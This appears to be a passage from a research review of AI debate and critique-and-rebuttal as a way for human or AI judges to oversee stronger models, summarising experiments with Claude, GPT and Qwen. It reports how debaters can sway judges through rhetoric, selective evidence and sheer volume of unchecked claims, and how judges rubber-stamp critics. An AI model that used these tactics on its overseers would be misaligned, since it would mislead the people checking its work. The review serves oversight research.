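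Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who does this can beat both the model and an unassisted person without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. The advantage over the model disappears once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

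The evidence for this is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the transcripts would show the same pattern even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis leaves open the reason for the original success and does not prove that people merely deferred.

It suggests a stricter test for rebuttals. An expert who reads a rebuttal should do better than an expert who rules on the points they know and, on all other points, either always sides with the critic or always sides with the producer. If a study compares the expert only with someone working alone, researchers could mistake sensible deference for good judgement of the arguments.

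### Evidence in place of advocacy

The reading-comprehension experiments suggested that a rebuttal may help mainly by pointing to evidence. These results support having the producer answer a critic only with material the expert can check, such as a line number, a missing calculation or a quotation, instead of arguing that its answer is right.

People seem to want to see the evidence behind an AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind each verdict, and they most often named this evidence as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation. In early trials, people only had to say whether a claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict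 and explanation. The researchers had to change the task to get them to consider the AI's output.

Help that people find useful doesn't always make them more accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured accuracy and reliance when participants checked an AI's answers against a document. Participants were faster with either retrieved passages or AI explanations than with the document alone, and no less accurate. They relied on the AI more when they saw explanations and less when they saw passages. An expert would probably want the passages, at least for a disputed answer.

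Applying this to a producer raises two problems. First, the fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study searched for material on both sides and had no answer to defend. A producer trying to save its answer could quote only what supports it, and every quotation could be genuine. The expert would then need the critic, or a neutral third party, to supply what the producer left out. Second, the study withheld the critic's verdict, whereas an expert settling a dispute already knows which side the producer and the critic are on.

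The second problem is that people may not check the evidence properly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some asked the same chatbot to verify its own answer. Evidence mainly helps an expert who treats the producer's reply as a claim to verify.

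Pointing the expert to a specific line should reduce this second problem. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, by contrast, had 20 minutes for open-ended research and could find something that fitted the AI's answer.

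## Full debates before lay judges

The fact-checkers who saw two opposing assessments never saw either side answer the other. Three recent studies showed people full debates between AIs, including the rebuttals. Debate made judges more accurate in two of the studies. In the third, rhetoric made judges more likely to rule for the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

### Judges with views about COVID-19

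*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 study, the researchers recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked these claims against scientific articles.

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both could use the relevant scientific sources, which the judges did not have. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either debater after each round. In consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a verdict chosen at random. Judges ruled on the claim before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

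| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Sceptics and people with mainstream views started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 did little to predict how well they would judge a particular claim. Both groups' accuracy rose by about seven points after debate. Sceptics also improved after talking to a consultant, and the extra benefit they got from debate was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.2). Most of the overall difference between the formats came from people with mainstream views, who did worse after talking to a consultant.

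Debate mainly protected judges with mainstream views from bad advice. They abandoned a correct ruling for a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant was wrong. According to the breakdown in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct verdict and about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If those rates held, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have left judges at least as accurate as debate did. A producer whose answers are usually right could easily exceed that rate with no critic and no rebuttal, but judges would still accept its wrong answers far more often than they would after a debate.

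Each task took about 11 minutes on average. If debates took about that long, judges would spend about 18 hours on 100 of them and make seven more correct rulings.

### Science the judges did not know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. The five experiments had 507 participants, each of whom read only one exchange. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

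Among the 92 people in the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who heard a consultant instead, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel was not viable. The debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".

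A judge who has heard of Concorde, or who believes the debater about it, can settle this at once. Many of the other false statements were equally exposed, because Carro and colleagues instructed the debaters to stay consistent with a general position on each topic. The debater with the false statement therefore had to argue as if supersonic airliners, controlled fusion or pictures of black holes did not exist. A single fact can refute that. A subtle error in a long proof gives the critic nothing so simple to point to. (No subject experts checked the statements, so a few of the "true" ones may also be doubtful.)

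The result is somewhat weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group's accuracy began ten points below the consultancy group's and finished nine points above it, but with groups this small, the final gap could be chance. The changes in people's answers are better evidence, with 19 corrections and four new mistakes.

Many judges still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Before it began, each judge had said whether they thought the technology in question existed or the discovery had happened. Those who were wrong about this chose the true statement 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who were right about it improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

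In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading it. This difference could also be due to chance. An expert who learns something from a rebuttal may be able to use it in the next dispute, but this experiment was too small to establish that.

### When judges are confident

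In Carro and colleagues' study, a consultant raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate made them more accurate but raised their confidence less, from 58 to 68.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence.

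Confidence was more useful in Carro and colleagues' study. They pooled people from the basic debate experiment with people who went on to discuss the debate in groups. Overall, 61.3% of rulings were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just over a quarter of the rulings. The 75% threshold left far fewer mistakes in the 2024 reading-comprehension debates.

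### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. For this analysis only, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority as its ruling. The majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

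Much of this improvement came from the debate itself. Individuals in the pool from which these groups were drawn were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Voting therefore added around four points and tripled the human time.

Discussing the debate afterward did not clearly improve accuracy. In one experiment, people discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, which was in effect a second, shorter debate. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. This second result suggests that further argument of the same kind may not be worth the time for an expert who has read a critique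 and a rebuttal.

### Rhetoric on one side

In these two studies, the same model wrote both sides under the same instructions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side an advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most suspected. Judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them about the case.

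Each debate had six turns. The two sides described the case, then argued for their suspect, then rebutted each other, and they could use only facts from the story. For most debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a common bias in human judgment. They tried four kinds of rhetoric:

- anchoring, which takes advantage of the weight people give to what they hear first
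- fallacies, which rely on people overlooking faulty reasoning
- jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert
- verbosity, which makes it look more thorough

The rhetoric supported the true accusation as often as the false one. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they correctly named the culprit.

Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that side used the rhetoric and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half of that difference, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using the rhetoric, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was significant by itself, and the study could not show that any kind worked better than another.

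In the debates without rhetoric, however, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, slightly more than when the first speaker used rhetoric. Compared with these debates, rhetoric seems to have helped only the side that spoke second. Only 72 people judged the debates without rhetoric, too few to tell whether this pattern is real.

The 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI model, so ordinary attempts might do less. Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the debates that failed until they passed. Training that rewards a model for swaying its judge could select for effective rhetoric in a similar way.

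The opponent also had no chance to respond to the rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the plain version of the argument. A live opponent could have said that a technical term added nothing or that a conclusion did not follow. The study shows that rhetoric can sway people reading a text written as a debate, but it is still unknown whether a good rebuttal would undo the effect.

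### Judges who noticed, and judges who felt sure

Few people could identify the rhetoric afterwards. When asked which side had seemed more biased, 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate named the correct side, and 11% also identified the kind of rhetoric. Nearly half of those who had read an ordinary debate also reported bias.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose its suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. But they were no better at finding the culprit. The side using rhetoric was as likely to be right as wrong, so distrusting it corrected some mistakes and caused others.

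The 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. Judges who reported experience of judging debates, experience of debating, or familiarity with the kind of rhetoric they were reading were no more accurate than those who did not. The judges most familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those least familiar, but this difference is barely significant and Liu and colleagues made many such comparisons.

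This differs from Carro and colleagues' finding that confident rulings were more often correct. The difference may come from the tasks. A judge who learns that Concorde flew passengers in 1976 has a good reason to be confident. In the detective stories, both sides drew on the same facts and disagreed about what they meant, so a judge could become confident only because one interpretation sounded better. An expert's confidence after reading a rebuttal is probably more reliable when the expert can say which fact changed their mind.

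The judges' explanations are partly consistent with this. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom at a party. The innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets, and the clue to the culprit is the marks that pointed heels left in the carpet. Judges who cited physical evidence such as the marks were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with four of 16 for those who gave other reasons. Across all four stories, the two groups were right 77% and 46% of the time, but the stories differed in difficulty and some offered little physical evidence to cite. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

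In manipulated debates, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated side 69% of the time, about as often as other judges. How the debaters present the clues may affect which ones a judge notices.

### How debate can help and still be open to manipulation

The findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Carro and colleagues, like the COVID-19 researchers, tested whether people became more accurate when two equally capable debaters argued, while Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one debater gains a rhetorical advantage. An exchange can inform judges on average and still favour the side that presents its case better.

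Average accuracy in the detective study fits this account. People were right in about 51% of debates both with and without rhetoric. The rhetoric changed who won, but it helped the true side as often as the false one, so the gains and losses cancelled out. They would not cancel out if wrong answers came with the better rhetoric.

If Liu and colleagues' average shift applied to the other studies, and only the side with the false statement used such rhetoric, accuracy after debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment would fall from 57.6% to about 49%, still above the initial 41.3%. In the COVID-19 study, it would fall from 70.1% to 61.5%, slightly below the judges' initial accuracy. The effect may differ between tasks, but an advantage of this size is large enough to matter.

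The detective debates also gave judges less to learn. Judges choosing between two suspects were right 51% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing, even without any rhetoric. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a ruling before the debate, so their study can't show whether the exchange helped. They had also picked misleading suspects and barred debaters from introducing new facts in rebuttals. By contrast, the COVID-19 debaters could cite scientific sources, and Claude could mention Concorde. An expert who can see the whole answer is better placed than the detective judges, provided the producer and critic argue about something the expert can look up.

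One precaution is to keep the two sides equally persuasive, for example by using copies of the same model as producer and critic. This would make the contest fairer but weaken the critique, because models tend to be better at finding faults in other models' work than in their own. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist, borrowed from courts and debating competitions, that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments before they rule, but they did not test it.

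### The first word and the last

Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously because an earlier study had found that the second speaker tended to win when speeches alternated. In that study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. In alternating debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker can attack a speech its opponent has just made, and it also has the last word.

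The judge in that study was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the questions had no correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show how much the last word would affect human judges, or how much less accurate it would make rulings.

Liu and colleagues found the reverse with human judges. Their speeches also alternated, but judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. In debates without rhetoric, the gap was even wider, at 75% and 32%. These gaps may reflect the difficulty of the stories rather than an advantage to speaking first, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their rulings, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

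Someone designing a procedure for experts can't tell from this whether going first or going last matters more. But in the sequence of answer, critique and rebuttal, the producer does both, so either effect, if real, favours the producer. The producer and the critic could instead write their closing statements simultaneously, so that neither can attack the other's final words. A study could also show the same texts to different experts in different orders, as long as the texts still make sense.

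### What a persuasive model does with more room

Results from debaters limited to 100 words a turn may understate what current models can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI models or people tried to change someone's view on a policy or persuade them to give to charity. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

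AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

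People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how much people felt the persuader had lied. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

These conversations about policy and charity were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody contradicted the AI. They also had no right answer. An opponent might expose some of the false claims, but 37 claims are much harder than 12 for a critic to refute or an expert to check. A strict word limit on the rebuttal would save reading time and reduce the model's persuasive advantage, while leaving room to correct a critic's misreading.

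### The part played by the rebuttals

None of the three debate studies compares the same debate with and without rebuttals. When accuracy rose, the judges had heard a second position, new facts and an exchange of replies, and the results can't separate their effects. The opening speeches in Carro and colleagues' debates were already partly rebuttals, because each debater knew the statement it had to oppose. In the supersonic debate, both debaters attacked the opposing statement in the first round. Judges may have decided then, but they gave their rulings only at the end. Asking for rulings during the debate, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would show whether they had decided by then.

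The judges were not subject experts either. Carro and colleagues chose topics that people would not know. Their judges improved most when they began with a mistaken general belief. Experts are less likely to hold such a belief, and they are also more likely to notice a false claim in a rebuttal. But experienced judges did no better in the detective study, and people can be experts in a field without being good at weighing arguments about it.

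AI judges are cheaper, and researchers often use them in place of people, but they responded differently to Carro and colleagues' debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn and more to lose than the human judges did. That is a reason for caution about the one direct test of removing rebuttals, which Elasky and colleagues ran with AI judges and summarise in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

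## AI judges with the rebuttals removed

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had AI models judge debates between stronger models, and compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering unaided. Elasky and colleagues report that debate in that study had weak or no effects on tasks where the judge could see all the relevant material. In 2026 they returned to such tasks with newer models, and also had the judges rule without the rebuttals.

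### A critic who is free to agree

In this version of debate, the producer answers a problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether the answer is right. Each then gives two speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges the answer. The critic can approve the answer, whereas Kenton and colleagues had required the second debater to disagree. Neither side can change its position once the speeches begin.

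The two sides write simultaneously in each round. In the first round they respond to the answer and the critic's stance. In the second they respond to the first speeches, and nobody answers the second speeches. The judge reads the critic after the producer in each round, so here the critic's second speech is the last one the judge reads.

The openings-only versions of debate and consultancy leave out the speeches. The debate judge sees the answer and the critic's stance, while the consultancy judge sees only the answer, without the two speeches a consultant would normally give to defend it.

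The coding tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, each requiring a program that passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judges were weaker than the debaters, sometimes much weaker. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged.

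A June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Producer and critic / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's stance | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
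| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini, 15.7 with Opus and 14.0 with the larger Qwen model. It made no measurable difference with the other two pairings. Where debate helped, removing the speeches moved the score by at most 1.3 points, and the judge gave the same ruling on 94% to 99% of the answers. Elasky and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from the critic's first statement. On mathematics, adding the speeches changed the score most for the weakest judge, which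 lost five points.

The result for the larger Qwen model on code is the most precise. The speeches changed 36 of 976 rulings. Based on the error rates, about 14 of these changes were improvements and 22 were new mistakes, so the speeches are unlikely to raise accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. The speeches changed only eight rulings across the two logic pairings, so those results are much less informative. The speeches also made each ruling on these three pairings two to four times as expensive.

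A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject answers about equally often, and that consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, on which debate still beat consultancy by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Opus and 7.6 with the larger Qwen model on code. These margins are smaller than those on macro-F1.

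### Few mistaken objections to answer

The same reader thought that letting the critic agree makes this more an elaborate way of grading than a debate. Giving the critic that choice is realistic for an expert with a disputed answer, since a real critic also objects only when it sees a problem. But it means that most of these debates had no dispute. The critic approved 70% of Gemini's answers, 79% of Opus's and 77% of the larger Qwen model's on code. Both sides then defended the same verdict for two rounds, so it is unsurprising that the speeches rarely changed the ruling.

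The next table shows the number of disputes, based on the critics' error rates. An objection counts as valid if the answer was wrong, whatever reason the critic gave.

| Producer and critic | Answers | Valid objections | Mistaken objections | Rulings the speeches changed | Net change in correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 120 | 35 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Opus 4.6, logic | 119 | 23 | 2 | 7 | +1 |
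| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 976 | 187 | 34 | 36 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 982 | 148 | 29 | 63 | +11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 988 | 216 | 106 | 132 | +2 |

On the logic puzzles, the critics raised only three mistaken objections to 239 answers. If a judge always followed the critic, perfect replies to every mistaken objection would raise its accuracy by 0.8 points with Gemini and 1.7 with Opus on the puzzles, and by 3.5 with the larger Qwen model on code. Gemini's judge accepted every right answer even without the speeches, so it must have overruled the critic's one mistaken objection by itself.

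More errors came from wrong answers that the critic approved, which a rebuttal can't help with. There were 10 with Gemini, 24 with Opus and 70 with the larger Qwen model on code.

The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, faced the largest number of mistaken objections. The speeches turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and only 28 of its acceptances into rejections. Without the speeches, it wrongly rejected about 113 right answers and correctly rejected about 234 wrong ones. With them, it accepted on balance about 39 more right answers and 37 more wrong ones. By the arithmetic of the invented example, speeches that favour the producer raise accuracy here only if they are at least 2.1 times as likely to reverse the rejection of a right answer as that of a wrong one. The actual ratio was about 2.2, so accuracy barely changed, even though false acceptances rose by a third, from about 110 to 147.

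### What the removal can and cannot isolate

Elasky and colleagues removed the producer's speeches and the critic's together. If the producer's replies helped and the critic's answers to them did harm, the two effects could cancel out in the scores. Two debates they describe show how this could happen.

In one case, Opus 4.6 as critic rejected a correct grid because it misread a 6 in the ninth row as a 7, a colour that could not occur. The producer replied by quoting the row again. In the other, the critic traced a correct program by hand but missed that a counter goes down at the end of each loop. The producer pointed out the missing step. An expert could confirm either reply quickly, and either would settle the dispute. But the critic repeated its mistake both times, so a judge in the full debate read the false claim, the correction and the false claim again. A judge in the openings-only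 version read the false claim once, without the correction. Neither judge saw just the claim and the correction, as an expert would if the producer had a single reply.

The judges' instructions also reduced the weight of a rebuttal. On code, the instructions warned that a producer has a strong incentive to deny bugs, and told the judge to do its own trace of any disputed input. In the logic debate that Elasky and colleagues print in full, the judge had to treat the examples, the producer's grid and the critic's official stance as the only authoritative sources, and speeches as optional evidence. A judge following instructions like these could ignore a good reply because it came in a speech.

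Elasky and colleagues repeated the larger Qwen model's coding rulings with simpler instructions that left out the warning. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge became better at assessing answers without a critic. Full debate and openings-only debate both scored 84.7. So on code, at least, the warning does not explain why the rebuttals made no difference.

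Some rulings changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In one coding debate, both sides correctly said that the program worked. The judge rejected it, claiming that a bug would corrupt the last item in a list, although the line above the supposed bug prevents that. Elasky and colleagues found several cases in which the judge accepted a right answer in the openings-only version but invented a counterexample after the full debate. The instructions to search for a failing input seem to have encouraged this.

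A human expert might respond differently from these AI judges, since people and AI models responded differently to Carro and colleagues' debates. The judges also came from the same model family as the debaters, so they may have shared the critic's blind spots. An expert would probably share fewer of them and so have more reason to disagree with both sides.

### Checking and summarising

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks objections instead of just summarising them. Among the five coding and logic pairings, both conditions held wherever debate helped, and both failed where it did not. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge was when working from the answer alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Because the two conditions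 always held or failed together, we can't tell from these five pairings whether one matters more.

Elasky and colleagues measured checking by having Claude Opus read correct rulings and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of full debates. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These judges seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking, much as some of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers relied on an AI's verdict.

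The speeches partly restored these two judges' habit of checking. When they read only the critic's stance, the gpt-oss judge checked 16% of the time and the Qwen3-4B judge 25%, about half as often as after a full debate. Neither became reliably more accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that such judges make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they check, which may be why. A person who checks competently could benefit more from the same prompting.

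The high checking rates of the stronger judges may be misleading, though. One model scored all the transcripts, and Elasky and colleagues had not yet compared its scores with a person's. A judge can also tick off many checks without testing anything that matters. More tellingly, when the stronger judges could see the critic's stance, their scores were always within three points of the critic's own. The June rewrite says that these judges were probably "just rubber stamping". With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, its judge's recall (the share of cases identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop must come from difficulty, since critics make mistakes on harder questions.

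If the judge mostly copies the critic, even a good rebuttal can't change the scores much. The scores could then have stayed the same either because the replies contained nothing useful or because the judge did not weigh them. Only in the second case would a careful expert gain something from the replies that these judges missed.

The expert's ability also matters. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written both sides of the coding debates. The larger judge scored 80.1 from the answer alone, compared with 66.1 for the smaller one, but both scored about 84.7 when they also saw the critic's stance. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points with the larger judge, and to 1.9 points with the simpler instructions, which could be chance. The speeches did not raise the score with either judge or either set of instructions. An expert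 who is nearly as good as the critic would gain little from the critique, and most of that gain would come before any reply.

### A tree that cannot exist

Elasky and colleagues illustrate successful checking with a problem called "Construct a tree". A program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and everything below it.

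The total is smallest when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1, which gives *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1. For three nodes the minimum is 5, so *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 is impossible. But the producer's program rejected only totals below *n*, so it printed "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

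A judge that saw only the program worked through the examples from the problem statement, marked several safety checks as passed and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge rejected it. According to the first version of the post, the critic pointed to the lower bound and gave a failing case, which the judge confirmed.

In the full transcript, the critic's official stance was that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the bound of 2*n* − 1 and found that the program would wrongly accept *n* = 2 and *s* = 2. It still decided to defend its stance because its instructions forbade it to change position. The judge chose its own test case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, traced the program on it and ruled that both sides were wrong.

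The producer's second speech mentioned the input *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, on which the program fails, but argued that the failure did not matter and urged the judge not to give weight to "hypothetical boundary inputs". Tracing that input would have led an expert to the bug, though an expert who took in only the speech's conclusion would have been reassured. We can't tell whether the speech prompted the judge's own test.

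Admitting that the test for impossible totals should use 2*n* − 1 would have been a better reply and would have ended the dispute at once, but the rules did not allow it.

The logic example that Elasky and colleagues chose is similar. The critic objected that one quarter of a wrong grid merely copied the input, then dropped the objection and approved the grid. The judge returned to this point, saw that the input appears only once in each worked example, and rejected the grid. In both examples, the judge overruled a critic that had approved the answer, so neither shows a judge siding with an objection over a defence.

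### The objection about zero

The example of failed checking comes from the gpt-oss pairing. The problem takes the disc of all grid points within distance *n* of a centre and asks for the smallest number of points to block so that nobody can walk out of the disc along the grid lines. The critic objected that for *n* = 0 the right answer is 1 and the program prints 0. The judge replied that the program has a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues say that the judge made up this special case.

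But the program printed in the full transcript does test whether *n* is 0 and, if so, prints 1. The judge was right about this, and the critic's objection was false. The program was still wrong, because it rounds *n* up to the next power of two and multiplies by four. This gives the correct answers of 4, 8 and 16 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. For *n* = 4 it gives 16 again, but counting the points on the edge of the disc gives 20.

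The producer could have answered the critic in one line by quoting the special case. The reply would have been true, relevant and easy to check, and it would have helped the expert reach the wrong ruling. The Python650 arguments raised this same danger, that a producer can correctly rebut a bad objection to a bad answer. Checking the disputed claim protects an expert from a false rebuttal, but not from a true one that leaves open whether the answer is right. To avoid the mistake, the expert has to rule on the objection first and then judge the answer separately. Only a reply that traced the program for an input such as *n* = 4 would have helped with that second step.

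This transcript is also unusual in that the critic's official stance was just "disagree", and its reasons appeared only in the speeches. Removing the "rebuttals" from a debate like this one also removes the critique, so a judge shown only the openings would have nothing to check except the program itself.

### When the correct answer is in doubt

Researchers can score rulings on code and logic puzzles automatically, but the scoring can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the same researchers found that judges accepted wrong answers 90% of the time with debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. They traced this increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. An automated review then flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

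One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, which the judge accepted and the test rejected. In a study of rebuttals, a producer that correctly defended such a program would appear to have misled the judge.

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their paper's main results because models often reached the right final number through steps that made no sense. A critic could correctly attack such a step and still lose the point, because the final number was right. A producer's weak defence of the step would count as a success. The mathematics scores in the June rewrite are therefore weaker evidence about arguments than the coding and logic scores.

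### The producer's defence without a critic

Comparing consultancy with its openings-only version shows the effect of a producer defending its answer when nobody objects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people usually decide whether to accept a model's answer under these conditions. On the logic puzzles, the defence had a large effect in both directions.

| What the judge saw | Gemini: wrong answers accepted | Gemini: right answers rejected | Opus: wrong answers accepted | Opus: right answers rejected |
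|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Answer and defence | 18.3% | 0.8% | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Answer and critic's stance | 9.2% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| Full debate | 8.3% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of all answers. The defence almost eliminated false rejections, because an explanation of the rule made a correct grid easier to recognise. It also made wrong grids easier to believe. Overall accuracy rose by five points with Gemini and nearly seven with Opus, but someone who cares most about false acceptance would have been better off without the defence. (In Gemini's case, the answers in the two conditions were not always the same, so some of the difference may come from the answers themselves.)

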